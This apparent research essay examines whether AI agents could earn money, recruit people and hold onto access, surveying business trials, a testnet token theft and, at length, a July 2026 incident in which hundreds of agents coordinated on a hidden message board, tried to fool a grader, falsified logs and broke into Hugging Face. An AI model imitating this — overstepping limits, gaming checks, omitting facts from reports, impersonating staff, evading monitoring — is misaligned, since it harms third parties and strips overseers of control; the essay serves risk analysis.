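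Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as its chief executive helped much less. The second agent ran on the same model and approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

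People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and handled every purchase, because Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay. They also had to stop it from acting on bad ideas. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic did not publish a total profit, and it would be hard to tell how much of any profit came from Claudius's own work. Office workers will buy snacks from an ordinary fridge, and these workers were also AI enthusiasts who enjoyed teasing Claudius. Its most popular custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. At the *Wall Street Journal*, customers' curiosity ruined the business. The newsroom took over a machine with a starting balance of $1,000, and according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending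 Machines Start Cartel*, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had also talked it into giving its stock away.

Andon Labs' view has changed quickly. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. By June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better than the vending agent, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both could be right, but an office vending machine has a location that somebody else arranged and customers who walk past it every day, and agents have struggled most with finding customers.

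### Selling to strangers

Andon Labs next opened a proper shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026, with an agent called Luna in charge of stock, prices and staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the rent at $7,500 a month and the early losses at about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. According to the trade blog post *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, it had taken in $2,000 in total by that spring.

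Luna forecast that the shop would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report from a visitor who found no customers there in September, under a headline that includes the words "losing money fast". The shop had received press coverage that an ordinary gift shop could not have bought, so its poor sales count more heavily against Luna than they would against a new human shopkeeper.

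Two later experiments let agents choose their own businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the first, in which seven agents each got $300 in a bank account, a computer, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The only money they made was $5 that one agent paid itself. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. Most of the agents were paused for most of the time because they had told the harness to wake them later, and one was paused for over 40 hours in a row.

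One of the agents, running on Qwen 3.8, offered paid checks of other people's software. When email services began to block its messages, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company Stripe would deliver those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate sales technique. The researchers stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. If a few recipients had paid by mistake, the agent would have ended the test with the highest revenue, so judging an agent's revenue requires knowing how it made the money.

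The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules. The agents could not contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within a day, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The benchmark lists 15 businesses, five from each of three leading models. Each started with $1,000 on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and all of them lost money.

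| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little on advertising, although it turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable made nearly all the sales, mostly of funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits. All 12 buyers came through Google adverts and received what they had paid for. A family that needs a funeral programme by tomorrow is unlikely to be paying for the novelty of AI, so this $826 may be the best evidence so far of agents earning money from strangers.

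The agents spent about $3,570, or nearly $300 per sale, while the average sale brought in $69. The funeral business took in $338 from two orders but still had the largest loss of all 15. Fable's five businesses may not be far from breaking even, though. They turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, they would have taken in about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, not counting the extra cost of filling those orders or any payment for computing power. Andon Labs cautions that five businesses per model is a very small sample, according to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*.

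Hannah Fry, a mathematician at Cambridge, and Brendan Maginnis, a software engineer, gave an agent a looser assignment. They connected OpenClaw to email, social media and a payment card, and let the agent, which named itself Cass, act for about two weeks. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how. Fry and Maginnis then threatened to switch Cass off and erase its memory if it had sold nothing by 9 a.m.

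Cass sent a burst of messages and posts, pitched the mug to the Science Museum, and told a newspaper's technology editor that it would soon be deleted. With this last message, Cass was trying to sell an ordinary mug through the novelty of a seller facing deletion. Nobody bought one. Cass had also failed earlier when asked to buy 50 paperclips. It found a bargain but could not get past the seller's checks against automated programs, and it used more than $100 of computing in the attempt.

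### Profits in simulations

Agents look much better at business in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presents the simulation partly as a safety test, because many dangerous AI scenarios require a system that can acquire capital. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2* (Andon Labs), an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

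GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench table in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A year of simulated trading cost $810 in fees for Astra and $104 for Sol, so either would have covered its computing costs many times over. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

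Simulated customers don't pay extra to buy from an AI, so novelty did not add to the profit. Some of it came from dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged less than it really had, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Such tricks rarely have lasting consequences in a simulation, but a real supplier who noticed might stop delivering.

The simulation also predicts real sales poorly. In November, Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test, recalled the paper about it, and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps. It placed small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts. Two weeks later, Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales in the real-money test, while Astra's successor sold nothing.

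Agents do worse in harder simulations. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which an agent gets $1 million to run a simulated software company for 500 days. The agent must pay for advertising and research weeks before it knows whether they worked, and cannot directly see what customers want. Most of the models tested by June 2026 went bankrupt, and a simple fixed rule with no AI beat nearly all of the models.

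### Freelance work and trading

Instead of running a shop, agents could do paid work for clients. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, measures how much of that work they could do. It includes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural plans, animations and video games, worth about $144,000 in total. Agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which would have paid about $1,700.

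Scores have risen since then, and the newest models would very likely do much better. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These tests are also easier than freelancing in one way, because the agent doesn't have to find a client, win the client's trust or get paid.

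Trading requires no clients. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. People set up the accounts and the harness supplied market data, but the models chose their own trades. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. Together, the six models ended with about $43,000 of the original $60,000.

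Any profit here came from trading, not from people paying for the novelty of an AI agent, but it is weak evidence of skill. The contest was short and the agents traded with borrowed money, so one good bet could decide the winner. If six people had traded at random, some of them would probably have made a profit too.

### Money for being an AI

By far the largest sum anyone has connected with an AI agent came from people who found it entertaining. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal by training an open model partly on strange conversations between AI systems, and gave it an account on X in 2024. It posted crude jokes, invented a mock religion and asked for money. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

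That October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency named after the religion. Truth Terminal promoted it, admirers sent some of the coins to its wallet, and within days the wallet was worth over $1 million on paper, though Truth Terminal had sold no product. The coin's total market value later passed $1 billion. Ayrey looked after the wallet and reviewed the account's posts, so it is also doubtful that the agent could freely spend the money.

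The AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, is a more modest example. In April 2025 it put four agents in a shared chat, gave each a computer but no starting funds, and asked them to raise as much money as they could for a charity of their choice. Anyone could watch them work and send them advice. They raised about $2,000 in a month. For their next goal, they wrote a story and tried to gather 100 people to celebrate it. A human volunteer hosted the event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

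Many of the donors and guests presumably took part because AI agents had asked them. The donors' money went to charity and the guests got an odd afternoon in a park, so they had little reason to be suspicious. These successes show that agents can attract willing people, but probably only while the requests are harmless and still unusual. Cass's appeal to the technology editor in 2026 failed. One failure proves little, but an AI's claim that it is about to be deleted is less novel each time people hear it.

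### Agents as employers

Agents can already recruit people for ordinary jobs. In 2023 GPT-4 could hire a TaskRabbit worker only with a researcher clicking through the website for it. But according to bzh.life, Luna found decorators on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also advertised for shop staff, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs' agent in Stockholm hired baristas for a café in much the same way.

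The people the agents hired had good reasons to accept the work. Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay, and its staff dealt with personnel problems. A decorator who has already been paid by card for painting a wall doesn't need to trust the customer much.

Managing people over time has gone less smoothly. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna fired someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written. Handling many requests at once has also been a problem. When about 25 journalists at Fortune sent requests to another of Andon Labs' agents, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything in a rush the night before the event. Petersson told Lichtenberg that it does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed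 by a hundred at once.

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a website meant for AI agents to hire people. Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent can search the list and offer a job directly from its harness. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, far more than there was work for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 job offers on the site. Only 99, about a third, came through the channels that software uses, so people may have typed in most of the rest themselves.

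The jobs included collecting parcels, taking photographs, holding up signs and posting on social media. Others involved getting around identity checks or posing as someone else, typically for about $25 per worker. In *I Tried RentAHuman, Where AI Agents Hired Me to Hype Their AI Startups* (2026), a Wired reporter describes offering his services and finding mostly publicity work for AI companies. One offer, to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office, turned out to be a marketing stunt.

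Nobody seems to have published an independent count of completed jobs. The money comes from whoever funds the agent's account, and there is no well-documented case of an agent paying a worker out of its own earnings. Agents on the site also benefit from novelty, because some people would hold up a silly sign for an AI but not for an ordinary advertiser.

Agents can sometimes get help without paying. The Qwen agent that sent the invoices also checked a programmer's software for free, and in return he recommended the service to his followers. He received something useful, so this looks like a genuine trade, though a very small one.

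### Taking money

An agent that can't earn money may find someone else's. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family had a training task that required it to put a program on Sepolia, a public network where developers test software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Using the network requires tokens, which developers can normally get free from special websites. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* relays OpenAI's account of what the model did when those websites gave it none.

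The model searched for accounts whose recovery phrases, which work like master passwords, were already public. It found one among 362 addresses that had enough tokens for the task. Its reasoning addressed whether using them was ethical and concluded that they were effectively abandoned and had no value. The model then spent what it needed and completed the task. Its final report left out where the tokens had come from, and OpenAI did not discover the incident until 25 September.

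The tokens were worthless because Sepolia exists only for testing, so the model was right about the likely harm, but it was wrong to treat that as permission. OpenAI also concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the owner's consent. The omission from the report is arguably more worrying than the spending. A person who had borrowed the tokens in good faith could have mentioned it in one sentence, and the omission helped keep the incident hidden for three months.

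The case is weak evidence that agents can get rich by theft. People run programs that watch wallets with public recovery phrases and take any real money almost immediately, so this search works best where the money is worthless. Stolen access to other people's systems, as in the theft of credentials at Hugging Face, could be worth far more.

### What stands in an agent's way

In all these trials with real money, people or companies opened the accounts. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and an agent has no passport or legal standing. An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission, but most landlords and decorators want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually check identities too.

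Microsoft's advertising service blocked Fable's account because the agent had no identity documents, according to GSMinfo. Some websites ask only for a date of birth. Fable refused to enter a false one, while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. The Stockholm café's agent wrote to the city's alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that when its makers told it to stop, it did the same thing again under another colleague's name. Checks that rely on honesty will therefore stop only some agents, while a request for a passport is harder to get around by lying.

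An agent must also pay for its own computing. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs used about $2,800 of computing in three days, or roughly $130 each per day. At that rate, an agent would need to earn about $4,000 a month after other expenses to keep running. Cheaper models can reduce this bill a lot. GPT-6 Sol nearly matched Astra on Vending-Bench for about an eighth of the price. But cheaper models also make it cheaper for everyone else to run an agent.

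Agents may be able to take computing power instead of buying it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a deliberately weak laboratory machine and set up a working copy of an open model in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than half of 21 models tended to copy themselves excessively when a simulated service came under pressure.

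The last obstacle, competition, may remain after the others are gone. If an agent can write a permit report alone for $5 of computing, so can anyone who rents the same model, and the price will tend to fall toward $5. The other sellers also have bank accounts, good reviews and the ability to sign a contract. An agent working by itself is therefore likely to earn the most where it offers something they don't, which at present is mostly its novelty or its willingness to do what they won't. Better models will not necessarily change this, because the competitors will have them too.

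### What this would add to a violent plan

Earnings like these would not pay for much. OCCRP found that some Swedish gangs offered minors up to €20,000, while 15 businesses run by the best available models took in $826 between them and spent over four times as much. A person who gave an agent a violent goal could also give it money, so an inability to earn is mainly an obstacle for an agent with no backer. An agent acting alone could in principle attract enough money through its novelty, as Truth Terminal did when it received a $50,000 gift. But Truth Terminal had a large audience, a named owner and constant attention, which would make it difficult to plan a crime.

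The helpers that agents have hired so far would add even less. They painted walls, made coffee and held up signs, all legal work that they could safely do for a stranger. Someone who commits a crime for an unknown client can't complain to a site like Yelp or go to court if the payment never comes, and the offer might look like a police trap. Criminal networks also rely on recruiters and reputation, which an agent couldn't buy on a marketplace.

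An agent could hire a worker to run an innocent-looking errand without revealing its purpose. That is a real danger for crimes that consist of errands, but a gang war requires people who know they are fighting and want to continue, and a courier job can't trick anyone into that. In the earlier calculation, the chance of success was small even if the agent was certain to find someone willing to act. With a modest balance and a few casual workers, finding that person would be far from certain.

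## What have agents done with access they took, and could they have kept it?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. They started with separate tasks, no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. Within three days they had internet access, other people's passwords and help from hundreds of other agents.

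Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers wrote the second with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

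From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer, but all of them could install software from an internal OpenAI package store that did not keep its users' activity separate.

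There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness. The 198 unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of what followed, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task could not finish it and stop, and with several days of computing it had time to try other methods.

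### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

On the evening of 8 July, an agent began searching the package store for anything that might help with its task. It concluded that the task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and left a short message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

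Agents had done this before. In May, an agent in training left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. OpenAI believes agents picked up the habit in training that had them work together through an official tool. Serious cases of unauthorised sharing became more common over one training run.

Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check that record, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to fool the grader, and OpenAI concluded that this did not improve their scores.

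### What the agents gained by pooling resources

An agent in these tests could work only until its computing budget ran out, but the board allowed a project to continue after that. About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research.

The second agent split the problem of fooling the grader into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided further. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

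No agent could have obtained some of the results alone. The grader ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could observe its own grading. The group got around this with volunteers, mostly agents that had nearly used up their budgets. The volunteers arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had finished, although this could make them fail their own tasks. One of these experiments revealed part of the command that started the grader.

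Other agents pressured possible volunteers. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run for an experiment. It believed it had already spoiled its chances by looking at the flag, and after some urging it decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents also invented rules for working together. They set up personal mailboxes, named an owner for each shared project, and let one another veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. The rules often failed. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work.

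METR judged that even a very long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have achieved some of these results alone. It also cautioned that the group never found a general way past the grader during the period METR studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. A single agent that submitted its flag on the first night would have done better than the group did in four days.

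### From cheating to a break-in

The attack on Hugging Face began as another attempt to learn about the grader. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records and asked whether anyone had a password. The next day another agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for everyone.

Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials discovered a flaw that exposed data on Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent confirmed the flaw, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board at the time, and over 90% of them took part. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's machines.

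According to a longer technical report by OpenAI, the agents went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a limited amount of other private data.

The agents' reasons for joining were often vague. METR used AI tools to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 66 as having a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The labels overlap, and METR did not check them in detail.

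Some agents had largely stopped thinking about their own tasks by then. They collected access and information because these might be useful to the group, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. One described its situation accurately: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." This behavior doesn't settle whether such agents have goals of their own, because they started out trying to pass a test.

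The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contain false entries, though all the false entries it found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated grader, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

### The agents that refused

A few agents did not want to take part in the attack. One read about the break-in on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to help. Another considered politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. A colleague vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that proposed it gave it up. The colleague appears to have been the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw.

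This is a strange place to draw the line, but it is relevant to a gang war, which would consist largely of manipulating real people. However, this was a single veto, and METR found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

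Agents were also quick to accept instructions from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on.

This easy trust helps explain how the group grew so fast. Nearly all its members ran on the same model and had similar tasks, and they could often understand messages that look too short for an outsider to follow. METR didn't notice any agents trying to free-ride on the group's work. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that copies of an AI would cooperate readily, but very little evidence about whether agents could recruit people. Gang members aren't copies of the agent that contacts them, and they would want to know who it was.

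The same trust could make a group of agents easy to disrupt. Until the last day of METR's study period, there was no reliable way to prove who had written a message on the board. Someone at OpenAI who understood what was happening could perhaps have stopped many of the agents by posting "STOP", though nobody tried.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The first sets of transcripts they received covered about 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and by the third visit they had a little over 90%.

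No one could read all of this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes). The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had by then "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted", according to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026).

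OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the investigation:

- It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.
- The agreed questions left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded.
- It could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

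METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) records that outsiders had complained about secrecy from the start. Some of the details that later emerged were embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted an alert on 27 June. OpenAI's staff had traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue.

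OODA Loop's *What Happened* is harsher. It argues that OpenAI's models had been sharing ways to hack and cheat during ordinary training, when they did not have the excuse of taking a hacking test, and that OpenAI trained them on the results. OpenAI concedes part of this, having found cases in which training rewarded cheating and so made it more likely. But METR's investigation did not cover the training, so no independent researcher has settled how much the training is to blame.

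OpenAI's agents had been building message boards since May, and METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. The break-in may have been unusually large, but the behaviour behind it was not unusual. This makes it hard to fully accept OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

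### How long the access lasted

OpenAI's dates give a rough idea of how long the agents held on to what they took:

| What the agents controlled | From | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store, as administrators | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| The July message board | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Parts of Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 13 July | 2 days |
| A group of OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | 20 July | About 1 day |

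The first time, the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and the engineers who investigated found that someone had taken it over. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the old message board.

Two days later, agents had built a new board. The model had been trained while such boards were in use and had probably learned to look for them, so the agents did not need to remember the old one. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents can therefore regain access even after every agent that first took it has stopped running. To prevent this, a company has to find everything the earlier agents left behind and deal with the habits the model learned in training.

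In another respect the group was very easy to stop, because even with their stolen access, the agents still depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

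A simple model shows why access that lasts a few days may not last a month. Suppose that defenders have a 10% chance each day of finding and removing a foothold. The chance that it survives three weeks is:

0.9^21 ≈ 11%

If the agents have three footholds and defenders find each one independently, the chance that at least one survives rises to about 29%. In practice, finding one often leads to the others. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

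The 10% is invented, and the true figure depends on how closely anyone is monitoring. In June and early July, OpenAI had several clues but did not understand what they meant. After the alert on 19 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the message board within hours. Within a week it had stopped all use of the main model. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, although it reached that conclusion in hindsight.

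### Could agents set up a lasting rogue deployment?

OpenAI had launched the July agents itself and knew they were running, but it had not authorised their collaboration or the attack. They were therefore not quite a rogue deployment, which would also have to keep its agents running without the company's knowledge.

METR had examined that possibility in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' reasoning, and described how they used and monitored agents. Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but, as METR explained in a later summary, they could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

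METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, its deception might have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

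Companies may have missed worse cases or chosen not to report them. METR also let each company withdraw from the study without public notice and redact non-public information about itself. In its notes on the study, METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

Starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping one. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an agent working inside a company may already have permission to start computing jobs, so it might only need to start one that nobody is watching. To last for weeks, it would have to keep its credentials working, maintain backup copies and avoid suspicion in network, cloud and billing records. Those records would also have to agree with each other if someone investigated, and one bad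 mistake could end the deployment.

Agents were poor at judging how to evade monitoring. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He put together 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Rein thought a rogue model doing anything significant would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

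A deployment that moved to rented computers would escape some of this scrutiny, but it would have to pay for them. 80,000 Hours mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four attempts.

The events of July fit METR's conclusion fairly well. The agents kept their message board for 12 days without making much effort to hide it from people, then lost it within hours once OpenAI began a serious response. But the incident could have lasted much longer if the agents had been better at hiding or the company had been slower to react.

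### Will limited skill remain a protection?

The reassuring half of METR's conclusion depended on what agents could not yet do, and Delaney and colleagues expect that kind of safety argument to fail first as models improve. In the spring, Cotra and Wijk, who led the *Frontier Risk Report*, and their colleagues similarly warned that they expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, because capabilities were advancing so quickly. Four months after their study period ended, agents at one of the same four companies carried out an attack involving hundreds of copies. The attack makes the forecast harder to dismiss but doesn't prove it, since the group collapsed when its agents stopped running.

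Sceptics can reply that hacking is unusually favourable to AI agents. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel urged his profession to keep it in perspective. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026), he accepted that AI was making real advances in offensive security, but argued that the world is complex and such advances often don't lead where people expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power also supports the sceptics' reply. The agents took over a great many computers, but this gave them no legal standing, bank account or authority over anyone.

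The sceptics seem right that agents' success at breaking in is weak evidence that they could stay. An agent attacking a server can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and hundreds of agents can keep trying until one succeeds. Hiding from investigators gives much less feedback, because an agent may not learn that it has made a mistake until someone shuts it down. Cotra and Wijk's warning would look much stronger if agents began to do well at tasks with so little feedback. So would the case that an agent could start a gang war, because an agent attempting that would also get little feedback and few second chances.

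## Would an agent pursue such a goal if told to?

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but a person who wanted a gang war could ask an agent to start one. A leading commercial agent would very probably refuse. How reliable that refusal is depends on which model the person uses, how they word the request, and whether the purpose of the work is clear from the information the model has.

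### Why a model refuses

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Its training text includes plenty of crime fiction, and it will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. Developers later teach it to refuse by writing rules about what it should help with and training it on examples of harmful requests paired with good responses. Then they usually let it answer many more requests, have people or other models score the answers against the rules, and reinforce the answers that score well. This makes refusal likely but does not guarantee it.

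Requests are difficult to judge when they could come from a novelist, a historian or a frightened neighbour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish such conversations from ones that move toward threats.

Another safeguard is filters, which are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a filter that stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator of the service behind them was back within days.

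Companies can also report users to the police. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, people at OpenAI review conversations that involve threats of serious harm to others, and may refer extreme cases. They misjudged one case. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* relays a CBS News report that OpenAI flagged and banned an account in 2025 but did not alert the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for referral. The account was linked to the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, and in February 2026 OpenAI told a Canadian minister that it had changed its rules for referring violent cases.

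Filters, bans and calls to the police can still work when a model has agreed to something it should have refused.

### What AgentHarm found

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would carry out harmful jobs, whereas earlier research on refusals had mostly asked chatbots dangerous questions. Its 110 openly malicious tasks covered 11 categories, including fraud, harassment, violence and terrorism. In one task, the agent had to find someone who made fake passports and email them an order. The websites and email tools were imitations, so nobody received anything.

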